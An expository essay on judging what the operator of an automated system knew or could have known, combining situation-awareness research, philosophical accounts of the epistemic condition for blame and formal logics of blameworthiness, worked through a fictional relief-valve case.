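# Situation awareness and responsibility: judging what the operator of an automated system knew or could have known

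## Supervisory control, situation awareness and the knowledge condition of responsibility

Much modern machinery runs itself most of the time, while a person sets its goals, monitors it and intervenes when needed. Engineers call this work supervisory control. The person who does it, the operator, may be a pilot with the autopilot engaged, a technician in a power station or a programmer whose AI agent is writing code. When the system causes harm, people often blame the operator, but blame is normally fair only if the operator knew, or could have known, what was happening.

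Two fields have studied that requirement. Human-factors researchers, who study how people work with equipment, call an operator's grasp of events situation awareness. Philosophers call the knowledge requirement for responsibility the epistemic condition. Judging an operator takes both fields, because human-factors research can help establish what someone noticed and understood, but not when ignorance excuses. Philosophers have theories about that, though they tend to test them on examples such as flipping a light switch or serving poisoned tea, rather than on operating automated systems.

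### Supervisory control

*Research and Modeling of Supervisory Control Behavior* (Sheridan and Hennessy, 1984) traces the term "supervisory control" to an analogy with managing staff. A manager gives general directives, subordinates turn them into detailed actions, and the manager gets back a summary of the results. An operator supervises a computer in much the same way, making only occasional adjustments while it reads the sensors and moves the equipment. The simplest case given is an elevator operator who sees a passenger coming and presses the button that reverses the closing doors. Aircraft, chemical plants and nuclear power stations are harder cases.

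Thomas Sheridan, the MIT engineer behind the framework, divides the operator's work into five functions: plan, teach, monitor, intervene and learn. Planning means deciding what the computer should control and when it should stop. Teaching means giving the computer that plan as a program or settings. While the system runs, the operator monitors it, checking that it is working satisfactorily, as it usually is, and making small adjustments without interrupting the automation. Intervening means breaking into the automatic loop to stop a task, start another or take emergency action by hand. Afterwards, the operator learns from the episode to improve the next plan.

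These functions form loops of different lengths. A supervisor switches between monitoring and adjusting within moments, often gives new instructions after intervening, and applies lessons to planning only after a long delay. *The Work Behind Delegation* (2026) extends the same cycle beyond control rooms to software developers who supervise AI coding agents.

*Interaction of Human Cognitive Models and Computer-based Models in Supervisory Control* (Sheridan, 1984) lists six functions rather than five, with discovering that the system has failed or finished as a separate step after monitoring. Another of Sheridan's lists, on the Human Factors and Ergonomics Society website, has "diagnosing" in the same place. The difference matters for blame because an operator can watch a screen diligently and still not discover that something has broken, or can discover it and mistake the cause. The five-function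 list includes all of this under monitoring and intervening.

Monitoring is also the function people find hardest to keep up. Baum, Kiener and colleagues (2026), in *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI*, point out that attention drifts, that anomalies come to look familiar, and that the more of a process the machine handles, the less anyone can monitor it without defeating the purpose of the automation. Sheridan and Hennessy had already conceded that no supervisor can be aware of every event in a complex system at once, and that a supervisor with access to all the relevant facts might still be unable to take them all in. They looked to designers to build systems that would supply only the information a decision needs, in the most understandable form, with alerts for failures and some indication of what each possible response would lead to.

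Much of what operators know depends on what somebody else decided to display, so an operator's ignorance is not by itself a sign of negligence. Operators also have to judge whether the displays are reliable. Sheridan and Hennessy imagine an operator asking, among other questions, "Can I trust those warning indicators?"

*A Knowledge-based Treatment of Human-Automation Systems* (2013) restates Sheridan's functions in terms of two kinds of knowledge. An operator needs to know the system's current state and behaviour, and the rules for how it can and should behave. An operator who reads every gauge correctly but does not know the rules cannot tell a fault from normal running.

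### Situation awareness

Mica Endsley, an engineer then at Texas Tech University, defined situation awareness in her chapter of Gilson, Garland and Koonce's *Situational Awareness in Complex Systems* (1994). It is the perception of "the elements in the environment within a volume of time and space", comprehension of what they mean, and projection of "their status in the near future". She treats these as three levels, each building on the one below.

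For example, at level 1, perception, a fighter pilot notices other aircraft, mountains and warning lights, along with their speed, location and other relevant features. At level 2, comprehension, the pilot combines these facts in light of the mission and works out the probable purpose of three enemy aircraft flying close together in a particular place. At level 3, projection, the pilot expects a certain kind of attack and so has time to choose a response.

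An operator can reach one level of situation awareness without reaching the next. Endsley writes that a novice may perceive everything an experienced operator perceives and still fall far short of understanding it. Proof that an operator saw a reading therefore does not establish that the operator knew what it meant.

An operator can also make a sound decision based on a mistaken understanding of the situation. Endsley's example is the USS Vincennes, an American warship whose crew shot down a commercial airliner and killed everyone on board. The identification signals were confusing, and the crew lacked correct information about the aircraft's changes in altitude. On her reading of reports of the accident, the crew's error was believing that the aircraft was hostile, not their plan for a hostile aircraft, which was to warn it off and fire if it ignored the warning. A full inquiry might spread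 the fault more widely, but anyone judging an operator needs to distinguish a bad choice made on good information from a reasonable choice made on bad information, because the two deserve different verdicts.

Endsley limits situation awareness to what matters for the task, and she holds that the relevant elements differ too much between systems for one list to serve both a pilot and a factory operator. Awareness also takes time to build, because an operator has to watch a process for a while to learn how it is changing. She expected automation to weaken awareness in one respect, because people who no longer work actively with the information may lose track of it and then struggle both to monitor the process and to take it over. Some researchers doubt that the concept explains anything beyond good performance, but the three levels at least separate failures that a judge would otherwise treat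 as the same.

### Control and knowledge as conditions of blame

Philosophers usually hold that a person is open to praise or blame for an action if and only if the person meets two conditions. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Epistemic Condition for Moral Responsibility* (2018) distinguishes the control condition, which concerns whether the person acted freely, from the epistemic condition, which concerns whether the person was aware of what they were doing, including its consequences and moral significance.

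In the encyclopedia's example, John presses a wall button and starts a treadmill on which Mary is standing. She falls and breaks an arm. Assume that John acted freely, so that only the epistemic condition is in doubt. There are four things of which he might need to be aware:

- the action under the right description, which here is starting a treadmill with Mary on it and not, say, switching on a light;
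- its moral significance, either as a belief that the act is wrong or as a belief about whatever makes it wrong, such as the fact that it will hurt Mary;
- its consequences, though philosophers disagree over whether he must foresee a broken arm or only some harm to somebody;
- the alternatives, such as leaving the button alone.

Not everyone accepts the whole list. Neil Levy holds that people deserve blame only if they believed they had alternatives, while Carolina Sartorio argues that someone can be blameworthy even while knowing that they could not have done otherwise. Philosophers also tend to require only that the consequences were reasonably foreseeable. This weaker requirement matters a great deal for operators, because it means they can be blamed even if they foresaw nothing.

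The epistemic condition is also called the "knowledge condition", but it may not require knowledge in the strict sense. Gideon Rosen imagines a man, Dorfman, who buys arsenic from a chemist notorious for selling sugar in its place. The arsenic happens to be real, and Dorfman's wife dies of it. Dorfman believed he was giving her poison but did not know it, since he had no good reason to trust the chemist, yet he is as blameworthy as if he had known. Many philosophers conclude that true belief is enough, although some require a justified belief and others do not even require a true one. If true belief is enough, an operator who correctly believes, on poor grounds, that a valve is leaking and does nothing about it cannot use lack of knowledge as an excuse.

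Ignorance does not always excuse, either. Suppose John mistook the button for a light switch because he had thrown away the gym's instruction booklet unread. Most philosophers would call his ignorance culpable and trace his blame for Mary's injury to his earlier failure to inform himself. Philosophers still disagree about whether blame must rest on something the person was actually aware of or only on something the person could have been aware of, and the standard for operators depends on the answer.

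### A relief valve with a misleading lamp

In a simple fictional case, an operator supervises an automated plant with a relief valve, which opens to let out excess pressure and should then shut. After one release, the control system sends the command to shut, and a lamp on the main panel lights up. The lamp shows only that the command was sent, not that the valve moved. A second screen shows the temperature of the outlet pipe, which reads high if the valve leaks.

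In the simplest version of the case, the relief valve is either stuck open or working, and the operator can either close a backup valve on the same pipe or leave it open. If the relief valve is stuck open, leaving the backup valve open will damage the plant. If the relief valve is working, closing the backup valve will damage the plant, because the relief valve will have no outlet the next time it opens.

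| | Relief valve shut | Relief valve stuck open |
|---|---|---|
| Lamp | Lit | Lit |
| Thermometer on the second screen | Normal | High |
| Operator leaves the backup valve open | No damage | Damage |
| Operator closes the backup valve | Damage | No damage |

Neither action is safe in both states, so the right one depends on a fact about the relief valve that the lamp cannot show. If closing the backup valve did no harm, a cautious operator could close it every time without knowing that fact.

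Suppose the relief valve is stuck open, the operator leaves the backup valve open and the damage follows. If the switch for the backup valve was dead, the operator does not meet the control condition, however well they understood the problem. If the switch worked but the operator took the lamp as proof that the relief valve had shut, they meet the control condition, and their responsibility depends on the epistemic condition. Endsley's levels help to identify where the operator's awareness failed. The operator may never have looked at the thermometer (level 1), may have seen the high reading and blamed a faulty sensor (level 2), or may have recognised the leak without expecting it to do any damage (level 3).

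### Available, attainable and actual

"The operator should have known" can mean several things, and disputes about blame often slide between them.

Available information is everything that follows from what the displays, alerts and records in front of the operator showed. In the valve case it includes the fact that the relief valve is stuck, because the thermometer reads high only when the valve leaks. The fact is available even if nobody looked at the second screen or could have worked out what the reading meant.

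Attainable awareness is what a competent, attentive operator could have learned in the time allowed from the available information, training and colleagues. It can fall well short of the available information. If the training manual described the lamp as a position indicator, and thirty alarms were sounding on the main panel, perhaps no competent operator would have checked the thermometer in time. Attainable awareness can also go beyond the available information. If the thermometer were broken, the displays would not settle the question, but a colleague standing next to the pipe might feel the heat and report it over the radio.

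Actual awareness is what this operator in fact perceived, understood and expected. It may include mistakes, and confidence is a poor guide to which parts are mistaken. Sheridan illustrates this by measuring the amount of knowledge separately from its accuracy. He treats knowledge as the belief that certain states of the world are true and others are not, and measures it as a fall in entropy, which is uncertainty counted in bits. A person who begins with four equally likely states and settles on one gains log₂ 4 − log₂ 1 = 2 bits. The relief valve has two states, so an operator who starts with no idea and becomes certain from the lamp that it is shut gains log₂ 2 − log₂ 1 = 1 bit. That is the most this measure allows for the valve, and the operator gains it even if the valve is stuck open. Sheridan uses a separate measure, calibration, for how well belief matches truth.

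### The order of questions

A court, accident investigator or employer judging the operator should take the questions in order, because the later answers depend on the earlier ones. Someone who reads the logs before settling what the operator needed to know will find many readings that the operator overlooked, but won't be able to tell which of them mattered.

1. What did the operator need to know in order to prevent the damage? In the valve case it is whether the relief valve is stuck, and the reason why it stuck is beside the point.
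2. Does blame depend on what the operator actually knew, or on what the operator could have known?
3. Did the displays, the alerts and any explanations from the system make the necessary knowledge possible? The lamp alone could not.
4. What would competent operators with the same training have noticed and understood in the same time?
5. What do the recorders and logs establish about what this operator saw? A log can prove that the thermometer read high without proving that anyone read it.
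6. Did other people hold part of the knowledge, or have a duty to pass it on? The colleague by the pipe is one candidate, and a manufacturer who knew how the lamp worked is another.
7. How much blame is left for the operator once the judge sets aside the knowledge of how things turned out?

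## Stating what the operator needed to know

Nobody can check the claim that "the operator should have known" against a log or a training manual until someone specifies what the operator should have known, by when, and how.

The time matters most. Suppose that in the relief-valve case the control system sends the command to shut at 10:00, the outlet thermometer reads high from 10:01, closing the backup valve can prevent the damage until 10:06, and the damage comes at 10:20. An operator who notices the leak at 10:15 knew about it before the damage, but too late to do anything. With the times fixed, the accusation splits into separate claims, some of which could be true while others are false:

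- At 10:06 the operator did not know that the relief valve was stuck open (actual awareness).
- From 10:01 the thermometer showed a reading from which that fact followed (available information).
- A competent, attentive operator could have learned it by 10:06 (attainable awareness).
- By 10:06 the operator knew, or could have known, that closing the backup valve would prevent the damage.

None of these claims includes a duty to look at the thermometer. The duty has to come from a procedure, a law or a moral argument, and a judge should state it separately.

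### The four contents of awareness and the three levels

Endsley's three levels only partly match the four things on the philosophers' list (the act, its moral significance, its consequences and the alternatives), so they are an incomplete measure of that list.

Knowledge of consequences fits Endsley's model best, because foreseeing them is close to level 3, projection. But Endsley asks what the surroundings will do next, while philosophers ask what will follow from the person's own act. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy lists Michael Zimmerman and Manuel Vargas among those who require a belief about exactly the kind of event that occurred. An operator who expected "some trouble with that pipe" would not meet this requirement.

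Awareness of the act is harder to match to one of Endsley's levels. The operator in the valve case does nothing, and may not think of that as an act. To see it as "letting the leak continue" rather than "carrying on as normal", the operator has to understand that there is a leak, which is level 2. But Endsley's definition covers awareness of the surroundings, not of the operator's own actions, and an operator who understands the surroundings perfectly can still press the wrong button by mistake.

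The levels of situation awareness may not include awareness of an act's moral significance. An operator might see the high reading, understand that the valve is leaking and expect the damage, but think it right to leave the backup valve alone because a manager has told everyone to keep the plant running. That operator's situation awareness is complete. Elizabeth Harman and Matthew Talbert hold that awareness of what makes the act wrong is enough for blame, and levels 2 and 3 can include that awareness. But if Zimmerman and Rosen are right that the person must believe the act is wrong, no test of situation awareness can establish that the operator believed it.

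Endsley's three levels of situation awareness don't include knowing the alternative actions available. She treats choosing an action as separate from awareness, as she did in her reading of the Vincennes case. An operator could therefore have perfect awareness at all three levels without knowing that the plant has a backup valve.

The philosophers' list leaves out perception (level 1). If John believed that Mary was standing on the treadmill, it makes no difference to them whether he saw her or a colleague told him. How he learned it matters to an investigator, because an operator who never looked at the thermometer and one who misread it may be equally ignorant for different reasons.

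Suppose the operator learned in training that the lamp shows only the command, but did not think of it at 10:05. Some philosophers count only beliefs that are consciously in mind at the time, so they would say the operator did not know. Others also count stored beliefs, partly because most people would blame a babysitter who forgets about a baby's allergy and feeds her the wrong food. A finding that the operator "knew" about the lamp should also specify whether the belief was consciously in mind at the time or only stored.

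### Listing what the operator had to know

Human-factors researchers have a method for drawing up a list of the necessary facts. In goal-directed task analysis, which Endsley developed to help design displays, analysts interview experienced operators about their goals. They divide each goal into subgoals, ask what decisions each subgoal involves, and then ask what an operator would need to perceive, understand and predict to make each decision well. The analysts ignore the existing displays, because the list should include what operators need even if no display supplies it. For the valve case it might run:

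- Goal: prevent damage to the plant after a pressure release.
- Decision: whether to close the backup valve.
- Level 1: the outlet temperature, the lamp, and the position of the backup valve.
- Level 2: whether the relief valve has shut.
- Level 3: how soon a leak would do damage, and whether the pressure is likely to rise again.

This list is only a starting point for a judge. It covers what an operator would ideally know, whether or not anyone could have found it out in six minutes, and much of it will have no bearing on a particular accident. One way to shorten it is to ask whether learning each fact would have changed what the operator ought to do. The outlet temperature would stay on the list, but the lamp would come off because it is lit whether or not the relief valve has shut. The analysts should also work without knowing how the accident happened, or they will put the relief valve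 at the top of the list because it failed.

*On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues, 2024) includes knowledge of possible actions, which the three levels leave out. It argues that a person overseeing an AI system needs the power to affect the system, self-control, suitable intentions and "epistemic access", defined as "sufficient knowledge of their decision situation". The person should typically understand what the system is doing, what state it is in, what risks and benefits there are, how to intervene, what each intervention would do and which results are most desirable. They can be unsure or even ignorant about some of this, as long as they know enough to reduce the risk, including an action that would do so.

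Sterz and colleagues leave "sufficient" vague on purpose, since different jobs call for different amounts of knowledge. This is sensible when designing a job, but it does not help much in deciding a case. Their account also has trouble with culpable ignorance. They hold that a person is morally responsible if and only if that person has power, epistemic access and self-control. An operator who threw the manual away unread may have no epistemic access at 10:06, and so would not be responsible then for preventing the damage. To blame that operator, a judge would have to go back to the day the operator threw the manual away.

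### Having a way to prevent the harm, and knowing it

Logicians have tried to say exactly how much knowledge is sufficient. They start from indistinguishable states, which are states of the world that give a person the same information. For an operator who has looked only at the main panel, "relief valve shut" and "relief valve stuck open" are indistinguishable, because the lamp is lit in both. A person knows something, in this sense, if it is true in every state that the person cannot tell apart from the real one. So even if the relief valve is shut and the operator feels certain of it, the operator does not know it.

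Naumov and Tao (2018), in *Blameworthiness in Strategic Games*, first defined blame without reference to knowledge. A person is blamable for an outcome if it happened and the person had a strategy that would have prevented it. Their example is a man who could have locked away a gun that a small child found and fired, causing a death. The definition works well there because anyone can see that locking the gun away would have prevented the death.

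The earlier definition works badly when people cannot tell which strategy will succeed. In Naumov and Tao's *Knowledge and Blameworthiness* (2018), a self-driving truck with failed brakes approaches an intersection where it should give way to a car. The car's driver sees the truck's flashing lights and realises it is not slowing down, but she cannot tell how fast it is going. To avoid a collision, she must speed up if the truck is slow and slow down if it is fast. The truck is slow, but she slows down and they collide. She is blamable by the definition because she had a strategy that would have worked, though Naumov and Tao doubt that a court would find her responsible.

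Their new definition adds a requirement about knowledge. For one person, it makes them blamable for an outcome if:

1. the outcome happened; and
2. there was some action that would have prevented it in every state the person could not tell apart from the real one.

The driver is not blamable, because neither of her actions avoids a collision at both speeds. Naumov and Tao then replace her with a self-driving car that receives the truck's speed by radio. The car can tell the two speeds apart, so if it slows down and hits the truck, it is blamable.

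The example separates three claims that ordinary speech runs together. Write *s* for an action, *w* for the real state and *v* for any state that the person cannot tell apart from *w* (including *w* itself):

- The person had a strategy: there is an *s* that prevents the harm in *w*.
- The person knew that a strategy existed: for every *v* there is an *s* that prevents the harm in *v*.
- The person knew which strategy it was: there is one *s* that prevents the harm in every *v*.

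The last two differ only in the order of "every" and "there is", but that order decides the driver's case. She knew that one of her two actions would work, but not which. *Reasoning About Responsibility for Taking Risks* (Gladyshev, Alechina and colleagues, 2026) gives a simpler example: someone can know that there is a password that opens a safe without knowing the password. A person can also have a strategy without knowing that there is one. If the driver had thought that the truck might be going too fast to avoid at all, speeding up would still have saved her, but she could not have known that anything would.

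### Three versions of the relief-valve case

The relief-valve case has the same structure as the truck case, and it shows a weakness in the definition. Suppose the pipe carries coolant, which drains through a stuck relief valve unless the operator closes the backup valve. The table shows what happens under each plan.

| | Relief valve shut | Relief valve stuck open |
|---|---|---|
| Leave the backup valve open | No coolant lost, no damage | Coolant lost, damage |
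| Close the backup valve | No coolant lost, damage | No coolant lost, no damage |
| Read the thermometer, then act | No coolant lost, no damage | No coolant lost, no damage |

The relief valve is stuck open, but the operator has looked only at the lamp and leaves the backup valve open. The plant loses its coolant and is damaged.

**(a) The outcome is "coolant is lost".** Closing the backup valve prevents this in both states. The operator is therefore blamable for the loss, even though the lamp was lit and the operator had not thought of a leak.

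This is hard to accept as an account of blame. Naumov and Tao say that a person need not know that the harm has happened, because a murderer is to blame for a death even if he never learns that the victim died. But their definition treats this operator like the murderer, even though a murderer expects the death, or at least means to cause it, and the operator expected no harm.

Adding a requirement that the operator was unable to rule out a leak would not fix the problem, because in this logic a person can know only what is true. If a leak has happened, nobody can have known that there was none, so every operator who loses coolant would meet the requirement, including those who were certain that the valve had shut. A better fix would need a separate record of what the operator believed or suspected, which the logic does not contain.

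One of Naumov and Tao's axioms makes the problem worse. It implies that a person who is blamable for an outcome knew beforehand that they would be blamable if it happened. This operator would thus have "known" that they would be blamable for a leak they had never considered. In the logic, a person knows everything that follows from their information, but real people do not draw all those conclusions.

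The verdict might still be right in some jobs. If the plant's procedure required closing the backup valve after every release, an operator who skipped that step could not use the excuse that nothing had seemed wrong, because a routine precaution is meant to be taken whether or not anyone suspects a problem. But the operator would then be to blame for not following the procedure, and the definition would give the same verdict even in a plant without that rule.

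**(b) The outcome is "the plant is damaged".** Now neither closing the backup valve nor leaving it open prevents the damage in both states. If those are the operator's only options, the operator is not blamable, for the same reason as the driver. The operator knows that one of the two actions will prevent the damage but not which one.

So the same operator, at the same moment, is blamable for losing the coolant but not for the damage that the loss caused. This is strange, but it follows logically, because preventing damage means guarding against every way it could happen, including by closing the backup valve when the relief valve has already shut. Preventing the loss of coolant is easier. A narrow description of the harm therefore tends to make blame easier to establish, whereas on Zimmerman and Vargas's view a more specific harm makes it harder, because the operator must have foreseen that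 exact harm. A judge should settle the description before applying the definition, and include in it any harm that the proposed precaution might have caused.

**(c) The operator can read the thermometer first.** If the thermometer is reliable, the operator can follow a single plan: read it, close the backup valve if the reading is high, and leave the valve open if the reading is normal. This plan leads to different actions in the two states, but the operator can start it without knowing which state is the real one, and it prevents the damage in both, so the operator is blamable again.

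This is how the logic represents attainable knowledge. The operator did not know that the relief valve was stuck, but had a way of finding out. Whether the operator could have found out depends heavily on which plans the judge allows, and the definition does not settle that. If reading the thermometer and closing the valve take a minute, the plan is available at 10:04 but not at 10:05:30. The operator must also understand that a high reading means a leak, and someone whose training never mentioned this could read the thermometer and still not know about the leak. A judge who includes every check that could have revealed the leak is holding the operator to all the available information. To apply the standard of attainable awareness, the judge should include only plans that a competent operator could have carried out and understood in the time.

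### Plans with several steps

The definition in *Knowledge and Blameworthiness* covers a single choice, so the plan in version (c) has to count as one action. *Responsibility Gap in Collective Decision Making* (Naumov and Tao, 2025) covers decisions that take several steps, working backwards from the last. After reading the thermometer, the operator can tell the two states apart and knows what to do in each. Before reading it, the operator cannot tell them apart, but in both states will know what to do after reading it. So the operator knows how to prevent the damage even before reading the thermometer.

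On this account, a person is responsible if they knew how to prevent the outcome at some point on the path to it, even if they no longer knew at the last moment. An operator who reads the thermometer at 10:02, answers a telephone call and has forgotten the reading by 10:06 is still responsible, because at 10:02 they knew what to do. Naumov and Tao also allow for a period of confusion in between, provided that whatever the person does during it will lead to a point where they know what to do again.

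It is hard to decide where the path begins. If it begins at 10:00, an operator who never learned what the thermometer was for may have had no plan that worked. But if it begins on the day the operator received the manual, the plan "read the manual, then check the thermometer after every release" was available, and the operator is responsible. Starting the path earlier handles culpable ignorance neatly, but it can assign too much responsibility. An investigator who looks back far enough can nearly always find a day on which some course of study would have prevented the accident, and the definition does not require that the operator had any reason to take it.

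Gladyshev and colleagues tie the knowledge to a time with an operator, Y, for "yesterday", meaning one step earlier. For a single person, the core of their formula is

φ ∧ Y ∃a K[a]¬φ

The harm φ is true now, and one step earlier there was an action *a* that the operator knew would prevent it. The K for knowledge is inside the Y for "one step earlier", so nothing the operator learned afterwards counts.

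### Other formal accounts

Some formal definitions require less knowledge than this one. In *Strategic Responsibility Under Imperfect Information*, Yazdanpanah, Dastani and colleagues (2019) hold a group responsible for an outcome if at some earlier point it could have avoided the outcome given what its members knew. They consider only "uniform" strategies, in which people do the same thing in states they cannot tell apart. The paper's prose states the same requirement as Naumov and Tao's, but its formal definition requires the strategy to work only from a state that actually occurred. "Close the backup valve in both states" is a uniform strategy, and it would have worked because the relief valve was in fact stuck. Under this definition, the operator in version (b) would be responsible for the damage, and so would the driver who slowed down. Gladyshev and colleagues avoid this result by requiring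 the person to know that the action will work.

An older family of logics, called stit logics after "seeing to it that", concerns what people do instead of what they could have prevented. In the versions that Naumov and Tao discuss, people are responsible for an outcome if their actions made it unavoidable, even if they had no strategy that was sure to prevent it. Epistemic stit logics add knowledge, and Jan Broersen has used them to analyse "knowingly doing" something. Roughly, people knowingly bring about an outcome if their action guarantees it in every state they cannot tell apart from the real one.

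An operator who looks only at the lamp and leaves the backup valve open sees to the damage, because that choice guarantees it when the relief valve is stuck. But the operator does not do so knowingly, because for all they know the relief valve is shut and the choice is harmless. An operator who read the thermometer and still left the backup valve open would see to the damage knowingly. Of the four contents of awareness, "knowingly doing" covers the act and its consequences, and knowing how to prevent the harm covers the alternatives. Neither covers moral significance. A finding of negligence usually cannot rest on "knowingly doing", because negligent operators typically don't realise what they are bringing about.

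The two approaches are still closely related. Naumov and Tao (2023), in *Counterfactual and Seeing-to-it Responsibilities in Strategic Games*, proved that responsibility for failing to prevent something can be defined in terms of responsibility for seeing to it, but not the other way round, so the language of seeing to it is more expressive.

### When no plan is certain to work

Version (c) assumed a perfect thermometer. Suppose instead that it is misleading one time in twenty, whichever state the relief valve is in, and that the relief valve sticks 30% of the time after a release like this one. Leaving the backup valve open then carries a 30% risk of damage, closing it 70%, and reading the thermometer first 5%. No plan is certain to prevent the damage, so by Naumov and Tao's definition an operator who ignored the thermometer is no longer blamable for the damage, although reading it would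 have cut the risk to a sixth.

Gladyshev and colleagues wrote their 2026 paper to deal with this sort of case. In one example, a patient has a 60% chance of dying without treatment, and an automated adviser can choose between treatments that lower it to 55%, 30% or 10%. None is sure to save the patient, so under the usual definition nobody is responsible, whatever the adviser chooses. Gladyshev and colleagues think the adviser is to blame for choosing anything but the safest treatment, and that a person can be responsible for taking a risk even if the harm never happens.

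They do not apply that rule everywhere. For example, a self-driving car on a motorway has a 0.001% risk of an accident at its present speed, 0.005% if it speeds up, and none if it stops in a car park. It would be absurd to blame every car that does not park, so for such cases they suggest blaming only those who increase the existing risk.

The two rules give different results in the valve case. An operator who leaves the backup valve open has not chosen the safest option, but has not increased the risk either, because it was already 30%. Blaming only those who increase a risk would excuse many operators whose cases come up, since their job is largely to notice and deal with existing dangers. Requiring the safest option suits the job better, but the requirement needs a limit, because no operator can check every instrument after every event. In the valve case, a judge would have to weigh the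 minute it took to read the thermometer against whatever else needed the operator's attention between 10:01 and 10:06.

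## Choosing between actual and attainable awareness as the standard

A judge who finds that the operator did not know what they needed to know must still decide whether that ignorance excuses the operator. Some philosophers blame people only if they were aware of doing wrong, either at the time or earlier. Others also blame people for missing what they could have noticed.

The relief-valve case can test both views. Suppose the operator learned in training that a high reading on the outlet thermometer means a leak. When the lamp lit at 10:00, they took it as proof that the relief valve had shut, then turned to other work. They never opened the second screen or thought about it, although the thermometer read high from 10:01 and they had until 10:06 to act.

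### Actual awareness and the regress argument

Zimmerman, Rosen and Levy have all argued for a standard that would probably excuse this operator. They hold that every blameworthy act is either something the person did while believing it to be wrong, or the result of an earlier act of that kind. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy sets out their reasoning as a regress. For the valve case it goes like this:

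1. The operator did not know that leaving the backup valve open was wrong. Ignorance excuses people unless they are to blame for being ignorant.
2. Nobody can decide at will what to believe, so the operator cannot be directly to blame for believing that the relief valve had shut. Any blame must come from something the operator did, or failed to do, that led to the belief.
3. Holly Smith calls this a "benighting act". A person fails to improve their knowledge, or makes it worse, and later does wrong because of the resulting ignorance. Not opening the second screen at 10:01 was a benighting act.
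4. A benighting act is an act like any other, so blame for it requires the same awareness. At 10:01 the operator must have known that it was wrong not to look, and that not looking might leave them ignorant of a leak.
5. If the operator did not know that, the judge must look for an earlier benighting act, such as skipping a refresher course, and ask the same question about it.
6. The search ends in blame only if it reaches something the operator did while consciously believing that it was wrong, all things considered. Philosophers call this akrasia.

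The operator never thought about the second screen, so they did not act against their own better judgment (akrasia) at 10:01. They are blameless unless the judge finds that they did so earlier.

The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Conditions of Moral Responsibility* gives a similar case, in which a pilot begins take-off without knowing that the gust lock is still engaged. A gust lock keeps the control surfaces from moving while an aircraft is parked. Most people would agree that the pilot is to blame if her ignorance is her own fault. The controversial part of the argument is step 4, which makes fault for ignorance as hard to establish as fault for anything else, a stronger claim than Smith made.

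Zimmerman and Levy accept that few people would meet this standard, because people seldom pass up a chance to inform themselves while believing they ought to take it. Rosen worries more about evidence. He points out that akrasia is easy to confuse with ordinary weakness of will, in which a person first thinks they should do something and then talks themselves out of it. An operator might think at 10:01 "I should check that screen" and by 10:02 have decided that the lamp was good enough. By Rosen's definition that operator is weak-willed but not akratic, and nobody could tell the two apart from a log.

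The argument also covers moral ignorance. If the operator knew about the leak but believed that keeping the plant running mattered more than preventing the damage, Rosen would excuse them too, unless they were to blame for that belief. Harman and Talbert reject this because they think an act can show contempt for other people's interests even if the person sees nothing wrong with it. But they normally require the person to know the relevant facts, so they would not directly blame the original operator, who did not know about the leak, either.

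The best reason for accepting such a demanding standard is fairness. Levy argues that people can reasonably be expected to do only what they could reach by explicit reasoning, and nobody can reason from a consideration they are unaware of. At 10:01 the operator had no thought that could have led them by reasoning to open the screen. Most philosophers still think the argument contains a mistake, because it would excuse most of the people we ordinarily blame. This implication doesn't refute the argument, since ordinary blame might be too harsh, but it has led many of them to look for the faulty step.

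### Stored beliefs and suspected risks

The smallest change is to drop the requirement that the belief be consciously in mind. Zimmerman defends the requirement by arguing that a person cannot act on a belief, or in spite of it, unless they are thinking of it, so a stored belief plays no part in their reasons. Rik Peels and others answer that stored beliefs often play a part in a person's reasons. Someone who goes to the park because they need a break may also be going because it is pleasant and their friends meet there, without thinking of either reason. Levy himself later accepted that stored beliefs can be enough.

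This helps less than it seems to in the valve case, because the judge has to find the right stored belief. The operator had learned that a high reading means a leak, but that is different from believing that the valve was leaking or that it was wrong not to check. A stored belief that "after every release I must look at the second screen" would be much closer to what the judge needs. A judge who uses training records to show what an operator "knew" should therefore check whether the training taught the duty to check or only the meaning of the reading.

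Another change is to require only awareness of a risk, not certainty of wrongdoing. Alexander Guerrero argues that someone who is unsure whether an act is permissible can be to blame for going ahead, because uncertainty about possible harm is itself a reason to hold back. Dana Nelkin and Samuel Rickless apply a similar idea to forgetting, and would blame people who knew they risked forgetting. Both views would cover an operator who half suspected the lamp and ignored the suspicion, or one who took a long telephone call knowing that it might make them forget the valve. Our operator suspected nothing, so they are still excused under all these versions unless they had some awareness earlier.

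### What the operator could reasonably have been expected to know

William FitzPatrick rejects step 4. He agrees that acting in ignorance is blameworthy only if the ignorance itself is, but he denies that the person must have known they were doing wrong when they failed to inform themselves. In his view, people are to blame for their ignorance if they could reasonably have been expected to inform themselves, given their abilities and opportunities, but failed to because of a vice such as overconfidence, laziness or incuriosity. His example is Mr. Potter, a ruthless businessman who thinks his methods are merely aggressive. If Potter's arrogance kept him from taking criticism seriously, he is to blame for not knowing better.

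On FitzPatrick's account, it matters why the operator never opened the screen. An operator who had stopped checking because "the lamp is never wrong" would be overconfident and probably to blame, while one who was working through thirty alarms would show no vice.

Levy replies that Potter does not regard his arrogance as a vice, so in his own view he has no reason to reconsider, and it is unreasonable to expect him to. This objection is weaker for most operators because they usually accept that procedures exist for a reason and that instruments fail. They therefore have a reason, in their own view, to check, even when overconfidence keeps them from doing so. The objection remains strong if everyone at the plant treated the lamp as conclusive and nobody had ever told the operator otherwise.

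### What the operator was able to notice

George Sher and Fernando Rudy-Hiller go further than FitzPatrick. They hold that people can be directly to blame for an act done in ignorance if they should and could have known better, even if no earlier choice or vice explains the ignorance. Sher's main example is Alessandra, who leaves her dog in a hot car while she collects her children from school. This usually takes a few minutes, but this time she walks into a dispute that takes hours to sort out, forgets the dog, and returns to find it unconscious. Most people blame her, even though she cares about the dog and leaving it for a few minutes was not wrong.

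Levy and Talbert think this reaction is a mistake. They suggest that people see a bad result, infer that Alessandra did not care, and blame her for that. In 2019, Murray and colleagues tested how ordinary people judge forgetting and found that they mainly considered whether the person had a good opportunity to remember, not how much the person cared. This finding counts against Levy and Talbert's explanation, but it does not show that the reaction is right.

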